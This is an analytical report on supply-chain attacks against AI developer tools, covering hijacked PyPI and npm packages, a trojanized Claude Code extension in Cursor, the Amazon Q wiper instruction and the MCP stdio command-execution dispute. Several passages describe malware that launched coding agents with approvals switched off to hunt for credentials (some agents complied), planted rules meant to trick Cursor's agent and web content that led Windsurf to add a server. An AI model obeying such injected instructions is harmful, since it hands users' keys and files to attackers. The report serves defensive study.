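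PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which hid the startup file under a different name and added requests for GitHub tokens. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The first quarantine had not stopped the attacker from publishing. Cline had similarly left the stolen token active when it removed its vulnerable workflow.

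TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, from an average of 6,900 downloads a day. That figure covers roughly half an hour. Over the full 39 minutes the same method gives:

6,900 ÷ 24 × 39 ÷ 60 ≈ 187

The true number could be lower, because projects that pinned an earlier version would not have fetched either release. It could also be higher, because the attack happened while developers in the eastern United States were at work on a Tuesday afternoon.

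### How the attacker gained access

Microsoft has confirmed the theft. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) writes for the company that somebody uploaded both versions "without authorization". He adds that the harmful code was in the published packages but not in the repository, and that Microsoft's other Agent Framework packages were unaffected. He doesn't explain how the attacker got publishing rights. Eight days after the attack, Microsoft was still keeping the repository offline until it was confident that reopening it was safe.

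Other explanations are guesses. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect a compromised account with permission to publish. The technology news site The Register suggested that an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation had been compromised, but KBY Technologies found that nobody else had confirmed this.

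Earlier in the year, according to StepSecurity, an attacker used a Microsoft contributor's account to compromise a Microsoft package on PyPI on 19 May and to plant malware in a code repository on 5 June. StepSecurity concluded that either the credentials had not all been replaced after the first attack or the contributor had been compromised again. This makes an unreplaced credential plausible in November too, but it isn't evidence of one.

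### LiteLLM and the security scanner

Investigators have a much better account of the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets developers use hundreds of language models through one interface. It translates each request for the chosen vendor and returns the answer. It needs a key for each vendor's service, so one compromised installation can expose several paid accounts.

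The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's automated build job always downloaded and ran the newest version of Trivy. The job therefore ran the malicious version, which stole the credentials it found there, including those for PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used the PyPI credentials to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

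*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three contributing causes: the team had not pinned Trivy, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived release credentials. Pinning would have kept out this Trivy release. Separating the steps would have done more, because a scanner with no access to release credentials can't steal them, however it was compromised. Trusted publishing, which LiteLLM has since adopted, would have left no long-lived PyPI token to steal.

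LiteLLM version 1.82.7 carried the stealer in the gateway's own code, and version 1.82.8 added a startup file like the one later used in agent-framework. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the stealer while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. According to Snyk, the stealer started a new copy of Python, which read the startup file and ran the stealer again. This repeated until McMahon's machine ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM, which he had not chosen to install. Without this bug in the stealer, the malicious versions might have stayed available for longer.

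The published accounts disagree about how long they were available:

| Source | Time available on 24 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS Digital | 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or 2 hours 59 minutes |

The first figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and the last from an alert by NHS Digital, which issues security warnings to England's health service. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It records that the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so 40 minutes can't be right unless PyPI's records are wrong. The difference matters to anyone deciding which installations to check, although LiteLLM cautiously told users in its notice to check everything installed until 16:00 UTC.

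### Downloads and downstream victims

People and machines downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with the package's normal traffic, about 1,700 installations a minute, to estimate how many users had not pinned a version:

1,700 × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000 expected installations

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI gives a range of 40% to 50%. The calculation assumes that traffic that morning was close to the weekly average, and it counts installations, not organisations.

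A much larger claim appeared in the OECD's AI incident monitor in August. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes the attack as "impacting" over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. An AI system wrote the summary, which names no affected organisation and doesn't define "impacting". The pipeline count is also more than three times the download count. A company that keeps its own copy of PyPI packages can serve one download to many pipelines, which could explain part of the gap. More probably, the count includes pipelines that used LiteLLM and could have received a malicious version, whether or not they did.

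The best-documented downstream infection was on McMahon's machine. He knew about it because the stealer crashed the machine, but most victims would have seen nothing. The true number of victims will therefore be higher than the number confirmed, though lower than the number of exposed pipelines.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with pinned dependencies, were not affected. LiteLLM warned that others might have received the malicious versions through agent frameworks or MCP servers that depend on the package.

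### Malware that ran with each prompt

MemOS is a memory system for AI agents that stores information from past conversations and retrieves what seems relevant to a user's new request. In September 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of its OpenClaw plugin on npm and one malicious version of its Python package on PyPI. The security news site SC Media reports that the security company Socket suspects the attacker used a compromised publishing account, because the npm releases lacked a record that the project's normal build process leaves.

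The plugin's malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and again each time the agent retrieved a memory to answer a prompt. Suppose the studio owner installed the plugin on Monday and gave her assistant access to a new bank account on Tuesday. The malware would have searched again when she asked her next question, so it could have found the bank key that a single run on Monday would have missed.

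The plugin also exposed users' prompts. Socket advised users to replace any password or key they had typed into a prompt. Prompts to an assistant are at least as likely to contain a client's name or the details of a private dispute, which users can't replace.

The malware ran when the model retrieved a memory, just as the malware in the agent-framework case ran when Python started. No model error caused the theft. A flawless model would have retrieved the same memory, because the plugin's purpose was to supply it.

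### Malware that gave orders to an agent

Attackers used the model more directly in August 2025, when they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. A script that ran during installation looked for AI command-line agents on the machine, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and asked it to search for files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

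Some of the agents refused and others carried out the search. Refusing reduced the theft but didn't prevent it, because the script also collected GitHub and npm credentials by itself.

Unlike a prompt injection, the Nx script's text arrived where the user's request normally goes, so the model could not discount it as outside material. The model could only assess whether the request was suspicious, which was difficult because a developer might sensibly ask an agent to find exposed keys before sharing a project. The model's response mattered, but the malware already had the user's permissions before it sent the prompt.

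A worm that spread in June 2026 combined both approaches. StepSecurity found that it planted four settings files in code repositories, each a way to run the same stealer. One ran the stealer when a Gemini session started, and another contained a rule meant to trick Cursor's agent into running it. A third ran it when a developer opened the folder in the editor VS Code, with no agent involved. A model that ignored the rule would have blocked only the attack through Cursor.

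The cases give different answers to the question of what a better model could have done:

| Case | When the harmful code ran | The model's part | Would a flawless model have stopped the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework | Whenever Python started | None | No |
| LiteLLM | In the gateway's code and, from 1.82.8, whenever Python started | None | No |
| MemOS plugin | When OpenClaw started and at each memory retrieval | An ordinary request for a memory | No |
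| Nx | During installation | Searching for files at the malware's request | Only in part |

### The objection that these are ordinary attacks

Arguably, nothing in most of these cases is specific to AI. Stealing a publishing credential and adding a password stealer to a popular package is an old method that works whatever the package does.

Three days after LiteLLM, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) recorded a stealer in the package pyphetools that used the same kind of Python startup file. A campaign in May produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them from the AI company Mistral. Tom's Hardware reported that this campaign also hit TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, attackers used credentials from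 the TanStack attack a week later to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension. These attackers seem to have chosen their targets based on which credentials they had already stolen.

Endor Labs, quoted by KBY Technologies, concluded that even the agent-framework credential stealer was designed mainly to target automated build systems, not agents. These systems held valuable credentials long before anyone connected a language model to them.

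So the objection is right about how the malicious code got in, but less convincing about what the code could do afterwards. The usual arguments for treating agents as different vary in strength on that second point.

The concentration of credentials is a real difference, at least for personal agents. A build server may hold as many keys as an agent, but a company usually has someone whose job is to guard it. An OpenClaw user may keep many keys on an ordinary laptop that nobody is assigned to guard. LiteLLM also concentrates credentials within companies, because it is designed to put access to many vendors in one place.

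The evidence that automatic installation contributed to these attacks is weaker. McMahon received LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, without choosing it, but ordinary programs install indirect dependencies too. PyPI's estimate that almost half of LiteLLM installations were unpinned doesn't separate installations by agents from those by build jobs. Bloom's monitoring suggests that agents install many packages, which would increase exposure, but no figures from these attacks show how many victims an agent had exposed.

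Always-on processes are not new either, since web servers run day and night. The MemOS case differs because the process kept receiving private text from its user, and the malware ran each time new text arrived.

The Nx attack is arguably the most novel. An agent can look for valuable files using a one-sentence description, whereas a conventional script needs rules for recognising them. The attackers also didn't have to supply or pay for the agent, because the victim had already installed it and signed in.

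### Isolation and its boundary

Isolation means running a program where it can reach only the files, credentials and connections it needs. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers began moving their unit tests, integration tests, security scans and releases into four separate environments. A malicious scanner could still falsify its own results, but it should not be able to reach the release credentials. Paulsen recommends also deleting each build environment after its job finishes and using credentials that expire within an hour.

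Agent developers often isolate the code that the model writes by running it in a sandbox. If the model writes a command that deletes every file, the command deletes only the files in the sandbox. This protects well against the model's mistakes, but it may not protect against a malicious library, which runs outside the sandbox.

Tensorlake, for example, offers remote sandboxes for running agents' code. A developer installs Tensorlake's software kit on their own machine, and the kit sends the agent's code to the sandbox. The kit stays outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions and the key that opens the sandbox. If an attacker altered the kit to steal credentials, the theft could begin during installation or the next time Python started, before the agent had produced any code to isolate. The developer would lose every key on the machine even if the sandbox worked as designed.

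Protecting that machine requires a second boundary around the kit, such as a container (an isolated set of files and programs) whose only credential is a limited Tensorlake key. A malicious version could still steal that key and read whatever the agent sent through the kit, but it could not read the developer's email password or publish packages under their name.

### Restricting outbound traffic

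The agent-framework stealer sent stolen data to a public service for testing web requests, and the LiteLLM stealer sent it to a domain that resembled the company's own. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have stopped both, unless someone had approved those destinations. Blocking known malicious addresses would have been less useful on the first day, because defenders had not yet identified these destinations as malicious.

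As with postmark-mcp, the attackers in other cases used services that their victims needed for legitimate work. The Nx script and the stealer in pyphetools both uploaded files to GitHub, which a company that writes software can rarely block completely. The company could allow connections only to its own repositories, but the Nx script created the repository in the victim's account, so the company would also have to restrict who could create public repositories.

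These restrictions are easier to apply to a build server than to a personal agent, because a build server contacts a fairly stable set of addresses, while a user may ask an agent to read any page on the web. One compromise is to let the agent browse through a separate process that holds no credentials, and to limit the process that does hold them to a short list of approved addresses.

### Knowing which components were installed

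When news of a malicious release appears, the package's users first have to find out whether they installed that release. A component inventory, which software companies often call a software bill of materials, lists the exact version of each package in a system, including indirect dependencies.

LiteLLM's own experience shows the value of such a list. When attackers compromised Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* could tell users that they were safe, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's models directly and doesn't install that package. In March, many LiteLLM users had found it harder to know whether they were affected, because another component might have installed LiteLLM without their knowledge. The LiteLLM team published scripts to search the logs of automated build jobs for the two malicious versions.

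Taylor tells agent-framework users to check their current packages as well as build logs, container images, package caches and internal copies of PyPI, where a removed release can survive. He also tells them to rebuild any affected environment from a clean image instead of just downgrading it, and to replace every credential the environment could reach.

Inventories can conflict with the advice to delete build environments after each job. If a build installed agent-framework 1.26.1 at 20:50 and deleted its environment at 21:00, an inventory taken the next morning would not list the package. The deletion would have limited what the stealer could reach later, but also removed the evidence that it had run. Companies that use temporary environments therefore need to store a record of each installation elsewhere.

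An inventory of Python packages would also have missed the MemOS plugin, which came from npm and ran inside OpenClaw. An agent's inventory has to cover plugins, skills and tool servers as well as packages, and the credentials each one can access. The studio owner could then see that the MemOS plugin had been able to read her email password, and she could change the password even if she couldn't tell whether anyone had taken it.

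## The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace: a trusted name on altered software

On 29 October 2026, developers who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the code editor Cursor received a copy that an attacker had altered. The extension lets developers work with Claude inside the editor. Its listing in Cursor's marketplace carried Anthropic's real name, so checking the publisher would not have revealed the problem, although the same check would have protected postmark-mcp's users.

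According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, just over 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users. Some reports treated this upper limit as a count. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*, for example, says that the extension infected about 5,000 people.

### What the added code did

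The research group OpenSourceMalware found 66 added lines at the start of the extension's main file, followed by the genuine code, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Phorion, a company that specialises in Mac security, found that these lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension itself had started. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes Phorion's analysis in detail. The added code tried to do four things:

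1. It sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the username, the public internet address and the email address in the developer's Git settings. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords, but not their values.
2. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely.
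3. It tried to turn on the computer's SSH service and open a connection from the computer to the attacker's server. The attacker could then log in through that connection, which is called a reverse tunnel.
4. It installed startup items so that the connection would return after a restart, and it retried a failed connection about once a minute.

Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, pointed out that the variable names, even without their values, showed the attacker which machines held cloud credentials and which to go after first.

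Suppose the design studio's web developer opened Cursor that morning with automatic updates on. The editor would fetch the new version, and the harmful code would run when it loaded. She could then ask Claude to repair a page and get a good answer. As with agent-framework, the code would run even if she never used the agent that day, so even a flawless model would not prevent it.

### Why remote access mostly failed

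The attacker's key works only if the computer's SSH service is running. Turning the service on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines.

The attacker had also made programming mistakes. On a Mac, the code was supposed to check whether remote login was off and, if so, turn it on. But it ran the check without administrator rights, got an error, and never tried to turn remote login on. On Windows, the code tried to install an SSH server through a Unix command shell that Windows doesn't normally have, as TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains.

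Cursor wrote that the attempt to turn on SSH would fail outside "highly unusual circumstances" in which someone had started the editor with administrator rights. But some developers will have already turned it on themselves to reach their computer from another one. Hall warned that on a Mac with remote login already enabled, the backdoor was ready to use. Developers probably enable remote login more often than other people do, so the number of usable backdoors may not have been negligible.

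Nobody appears to have published that number or said whether the attacker logged in to any of the machines. Phorion suggested searching SSH logs for logins that used the attacker's key and appeared to come from the machine itself, as logins through a reverse tunnel do.

Even where remote access failed, the code still added the key, installed its startup items and sent the description of the machine. Uninstalling the extension left the startup items in place, so Cursor published separate clean-up scripts. Cursor also had the attacker's server taken offline.

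### Where the altered copy came from

Phorion first reported finding the package on Open VSX, an extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. This was a natural assumption, because extensions that appear in Cursor normally come from there. Microsoft's terms don't let other companies' editors use its marketplace, and SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025.

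According to CoinTurk's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*, OpenSourceMalware named Open VSX too and said it couldn't tell how the code had got in. CoinTurk told anyone who had installed version 2.1.313 from Open VSX to treat their computer as compromised. Users of other editors who followed that advice would have searched for a backdoor they didn't have.

Cursor placed the altered copy in its own marketplace from the start and said that Anthropic had not developed it. On 30 October, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, disputed the reports about Open VSX. Microsoft published an analysis the same day. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic had told Microsoft that Anthropic's systems were not breached.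 Punto Informatico adds that Anthropic ruled out a compromise of its employees' laptops.

The list of affected versions also changed. Cursor listed only version 2.1.313 in its first notice, but had added 2.1.312 by early November. A developer with 2.1.312 who read only the first notice could reasonably have concluded that their copy was safe.

Cursor explained the break-in on 13 November, a date given by Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). It traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. The steps below follow Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*:

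1. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy data from storage that the two companies shared. It contained records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.
3. Some of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter online services where Cursor kept archived code, support data and credentials that customers had sent to its support staff.
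4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put the altered extension in the marketplace's cache, the store of copies from which Cursor serves extensions.

The cache explains why the early reports conflicted. The attacker replaced Cursor's copy, so Cursor's users received altered software under the same name while the original on Open VSX remained clean. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension was compromised. The attacker didn't need Anthropic's account, although an early report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), described the package as published under Anthropic's verified account, which was how it looked to users.

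### Choosing the cause to correct

The Fireworks key blamed in headlines about Cursor's report was the earliest known step in the attack, but it isn't necessarily the best choice of root cause. TecnoAndroid reports that Cursor noticed the intrusion, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but that the attacker already held a credential that could publish to the marketplace. As in the Cline case, revoking other credentials did not help while the one that could publish still worked.

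The more useful cause for Cursor to correct is probably that one stolen credential was enough to change what users received under another company's name. If Cursor had compared each cached file with the publisher's original before serving it, the attack would have failed at the last step, however the attacker had obtained the credential. Fireworks would have to correct whatever exposed the key, which remains unclear.

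Investigators need detailed session records to work out what an agent did, but in this case the records gave the attacker a way in. Cursor says the exposure was small. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports Cursor's figures as fewer than 0.05% of users with exposed records and fewer than 0.01% of customers with compromised API credentials. However, an attacker may need only one working credential to reach the next system. Companies can reduce this risk by removing credentials from the records before storing or sharing them.

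### Amazon Q: an official release with an added instruction

By contrast, the altered Amazon Q extension of July 2025 came from Amazon itself, and the attacker intended an AI agent to do the damage.

Amazon said in a security bulletin that an access token in the extension's automated build settings had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included that code in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to instruct Amazon's command-line agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

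The attacker's error prevented the damage, so the case doesn't show how the model would have responded. A model that made no mistakes could have refused, because few users want an assistant to erase all their data. Refusing would have been easier than in the Nx attack a month later, where the request looked more like ordinary work.

Programming errors limited both the Amazon Q and Claude Code attacks, but the Claude Code attack had more room for error. It needed separate code for each operating system, and the code added to the extension failed in different ways on Macs and on Windows. An attacker who instructs an agent, as in the Nx attack, avoids much of that programming but depends on the model following the instructions.

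Attackers used the approach again on 27 and 28 February 2026. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* describes two malicious versions of the official extension for Trivy, the security scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM the following month. The added code tried to take control of coding agents on the developer's machine, including Claude, Codex and Gemini. StepSecurity confirmed that the attackers had stolen a token and used it to take over Trivy's code repository, which let them publish the malicious versions on Open VSX.

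Comparing the downloaded file with the publisher's release would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension, but not Amazon's, because Amazon's official release was itself the altered version. Someone at Amazon would have had to notice the added code before the release went out.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that the agent did not check

Careful organisations review a plugin's code and pin the version they reviewed. On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR reported a way around this safeguard in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* traces the problem to a missing check in the agents themselves.

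A marketplace pins a plugin by listing the hash of one commit, a saved state of the plugin's code. The agent asks the plugin's repository for that commit and installs what it receives. According to AIR, none of the four agents checked that it had received the right commit. An attacker who controlled the repository could make the agent install different code.

In one version of the attack, the attacker gives a branch a name that looks like a commit hash. GitHub doesn't allow such names, but some other code hosts that the agents support do, so a marketplace could block this version by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. That would not help Gemini CLI, which AIR says has a different variant of the flaw. In either case, the agent can prevent the attack by comparing the commit it received with the pin before running anything.

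The attacker must first control a plugin's repository, and the victim must already have that plugin installed. AIR cites its own earlier research as evidence that attackers can realistically gain this control. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

Some of AIR's other claims deserve more caution. It calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent installs the malicious code without any user action. That presumably depends on automatic updates, which Claude Code leaves off by default for third-party marketplaces. AIR's "millions of agents affected" measures exposure, not attacks. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but Khan had published the flaw in Cline's release process seven months earlier.

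AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. It says that customers who use them were not affected, but also that no marketplace can fully fix the flaw. Both statements can be true if its products check the code that reaches the agent. However, AIR has an interest in making other marketplaces look unsafe.

The claim that all four agents share the flaw is based on AIR's account. AIR tells users to update, which suggests fixes exist, but a company that relies on pinning should look in its vendor's advisory for the first version that checks the commit.

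### What a verified publisher badge certifies

A verified badge normally means that a marketplace has checked who controls a publisher's name, which helps against imitations. SC Media reports that a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language in Cursor. After Open VSX removed the fake, another appeared that copied the name of the real extension's publisher but used a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l". The two letters look identical in Cursor's interface. A reliable badge on the genuine listing would have helped users tell it from the fake.

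A badge doesn't certify that the publisher approved a particular version, that the marketplace is serving the file the publisher uploaded, or that the code is safe. The cases differ in which of these went wrong:

| Case | Was the publisher's name genuine? | What had changed | Check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Solidity extension | No | The publisher | Confirming the publisher's identity |
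| Claude Code in Cursor | Yes | The marketplace's copy | Comparing the file with Anthropic's release |
| Amazon Q | Yes | Amazon's own source code | Reviewing the code before release |
| Plugin4Shell, as AIR describes it | Yes | The code behind a reviewed pin | Comparing the installed commit with the pin |

Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes a related problem, discussed later, in which editors recommended extensions that nobody had published.

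A digital signature can connect a name to a particular file, but the protection it gives depends on who signs. If Anthropic signed its extension with its own private key and Cursor's editor rejected any copy without that signature, an attacker with only Cursor's credentials could not produce a file the editor would accept. A signature added by the marketplace would be weaker, because someone who broke into the marketplace might also be able to sign files. Neither kind of signature would have stopped the altered Amazon Q extension, because Amazon's own release process would have signed it.

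After an earlier incident, the operators of Open VSX announced that they would scan extensions when publishers submit them (Eclipse Foundation, *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, 2025). Those scans could catch malicious code in a normal submission, but they could not have caught the altered Claude Code extension, because the attacker put the files straight into Cursor's cache and never submitted them to Open VSX.

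Sharma argued for monitoring what an extension does after installation, telling Help Net Security that a coding extension that adds SSH keys "should be caught in seconds". iXBT reports that Phorion first noticed the attack through suspicious activity on users' computers, which partly supports his argument. But coding agents are harder to monitor than most extensions because they run commands and edit files as part of their normal work. A developer might ask Claude to set up an SSH key, and a monitor would have to distinguish that change from one made by code that ran before she had typed anything.

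## The dispute over command execution in MCP

On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that the official code for the Model Context Protocol will run any command in a tool server's settings. Nobody had tampered with this code, as someone had with the extension in Cursor's marketplace, or written it to deceive, as with postmark-mcp. Anthropic replied that the code was working as expected. The companies largely agree about what the code does but disagree about who should prevent the harm.

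### How a local tool server starts

The harness starts a local tool server by running a command from a settings file. For the studio's email server, the command might name a program that runs JavaScript and the file that contains the server's code. The harness then sends requests to the server through a channel called standard input and reads its replies through another called standard output. In MCP, this arrangement is called stdio.

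The harness can't determine whether a command starts a tool server until the program replies. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a command that does something else, such as deleting files, produces an error message only after it has run.

This is harmless when the studio's owner writes the setting, because she could type the same command into her terminal. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says the protocol's designers had this situation in mind, where a single AI application communicates with a server on the same computer.

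Suppose instead that the owner uses a website for building agents, and the site has a form for adding tool servers. If the site's code copies the form's contents into the command setting, anyone who can open the form can run programs on the site's machine. The danger depends on who supplies the command:

| Who supplies the command | Where it runs | What that person gains |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, in her own settings file | Her laptop | Nothing she didn't already have |
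| A stranger whose ready-made settings she accepts | Her laptop | The permissions of her account |
| A visitor to a web form | The site operator's machine | The permissions of the operator's program |
| The author of a web page that leads an agent to edit its settings | The agent user's laptop | The permissions of that user's account |

Only the last of these attacks depends on the model's decisions. With the web form, the harness runs the command to connect to the server, so a better model would not prevent the attack.

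### What OX Security tested

The researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter their own server command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that they first suspected a LangChain library, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code that the library used. They then looked for other products that passed outsiders' text to the same code.

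OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the results into four families:

- Some products accepted a command through a web form. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, gave a session token to anyone who asked, so an attacker needed no account.
- Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a short list of programs, but some of the permitted programs could run other commands.
- In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could lead the agent to add a server to its own settings. The editor then started that server without asking the user.
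- The forms for Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote servers, but the machines behind them also accepted requests to start a local one.

The study's strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms, which shows that the flaw worked outside a laboratory. The severity varied between products. For example, an attacker needed an account to exploit LiteLLM, so a company that gave accounts only to trusted staff faced less risk than one running Bisheng, where anyone could register.

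OX Security's announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, describes the fourth family differently. It reports that OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries and nine accepted it. The result is worrying, but it concerns how registries review submissions. A malicious server can do harm through its own code, whatever rules the harness applies to startup commands.

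The announcement also lists both Cursor and Windsurf under "zero-click" attacks, but according to its Q&A, Windsurf was the only editor that could be attacked without any action from the user.

### The estimate of 200,000 servers

OX counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that there were up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX extrapolated the larger number from the smaller one. The multiplier is large:

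200,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 29

For every server OX found on the public internet, it assumed there were about 28 more that it couldn't see. Neither the announcement nor VentureBeat explains the basis for that ratio.

The estimate also depends on what counts as "vulnerable". A private server whose owner writes all its settings uses the same code as LangFlow, but no outsider can supply the command. VentureBeat's claim that any team using stdio was exposed is too broad for the same reason. Most of the 150 million downloaded copies in the announcement's title may have run only commands that their users chose.

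Scans of particular products give a better idea of the risk. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. In a separate scan, the security company Intruder found more than 300, of which 25 (about 8%) required no login. It also found more than 2,650 Flowise installations, of which 92 (about 3.5%) required no login. The LangFlow percentage may understate exposure, because OX found that a visitor could obtain a session token without logging in.

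### The case for changing the official code

OX argues that the same mistake keeps recurring. The official code exists in several programming languages, and every version starts local servers the same way. LangChain's library and the FastMCP library pass the settings on unchanged. A developer who builds on any of them can connect a web form to the command setting in a few lines of code without seeing a warning. The advisory describes 17 affected products, so many teams made similar mistakes independently.

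The researchers argued that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix a weakness in code they had reason to trust. "Developers are not security engineers," they said, according to ITPro. The Flowise case supports this argument, because its developers recognised the danger and wrote a filter, but the filter could still be bypassed.

OX suggested that Anthropic make several changes. In one, developers would write the permitted commands in advance and users would only choose among them. In another, the official code would run arbitrary commands only if the developer switched on an option with "unsafe" in its name. The announcement also proposes adding an allowlist, a list of permitted commands, to the official code.

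The Flowise result is evidence against a simple allowlist, because a list of program names in the official code could have the same gap. Letting users choose only from complete, prewritten commands would close that gap, but it would also stop them from adding their own local servers.

### The case for leaving it alone

Stdio is meant to start programs. The argument for Anthropic's position is that whoever controls the settings file has the right to run commands on that machine. VentureBeat adds that restricting stdio would either break its ability to start programs or move the harmful content into the program that the harness starts. For instance, an allowlist that permitted Python would also permit a harmful Python script. Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat, and its replies to OX are public only through OX, so this argument is partly other people's reconstruction.

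Ordinary programming languages work the same way. Python has a standard function for starting another program, and it runs whatever command it receives. When a website passes a visitor's text to that function, security researchers normally blame the website. LangChain also called the behaviour expected. It later gave Shaikh and Montaruli a similar answer, that its library should pass tool descriptions on unchanged.

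Anthropic also told OX, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that it did not consider this "a valid security vulnerability" because the user had to approve the change to the settings file. That argument fits a coding editor, where an agent proposes a change and the user can refuse it, but not a web form, where the attacker submits the command and the owner of the machine never sees a request for approval.

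Approval also helps only when users know what they are approving. OX found that coding assistants could get permission to edit the settings file without the user knowing what the edit contained. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal for such a rule, notes that Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent windows for this kind of installation.

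Anthropic's argument is strong against limiting which commands the code can run, but it is weaker against OX's "unsafe" option. That option would leave stdio working and make the danger visible to anyone reviewing a product's code. Existing programs would stop working until their developers added it, and some developers would surely copy it from an example without thinking. OX didn't test how many of the 17 products the option would have protected.

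The choice of root cause depends on which failure an investigator wants to prevent. If someone breaks into one company through a LangFlow form, the form is the better answer because LangFlow's developers can fix it themselves. The shared default better explains why similar attacks work on so many products, and only the maintainers of the official code can change it for everyone.

### What has changed since the first report

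Anthropic updated its security policy nine days after OX first contacted the company in January 2026. The new policy recommended caution with stdio adapters, the components that connect an application to local servers. ITPro reports that it also made developers responsible for securing their code. The researchers told VentureBeat that the update fixed nothing, and VentureBeat found no change to the protocol's design by 1 May.

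Anthropic had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so a change would now go through the protocol's own project. A later copy of the Model Context Protocol project's security policy says that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it. It adds that anyone who deploys such a server with reduced permissions must also enforce that limit, since stdio "is not a sandbox". This passage covers attacks between the two programs connected by stdio, while OX's complaint is about an outsider who chooses which program to start.

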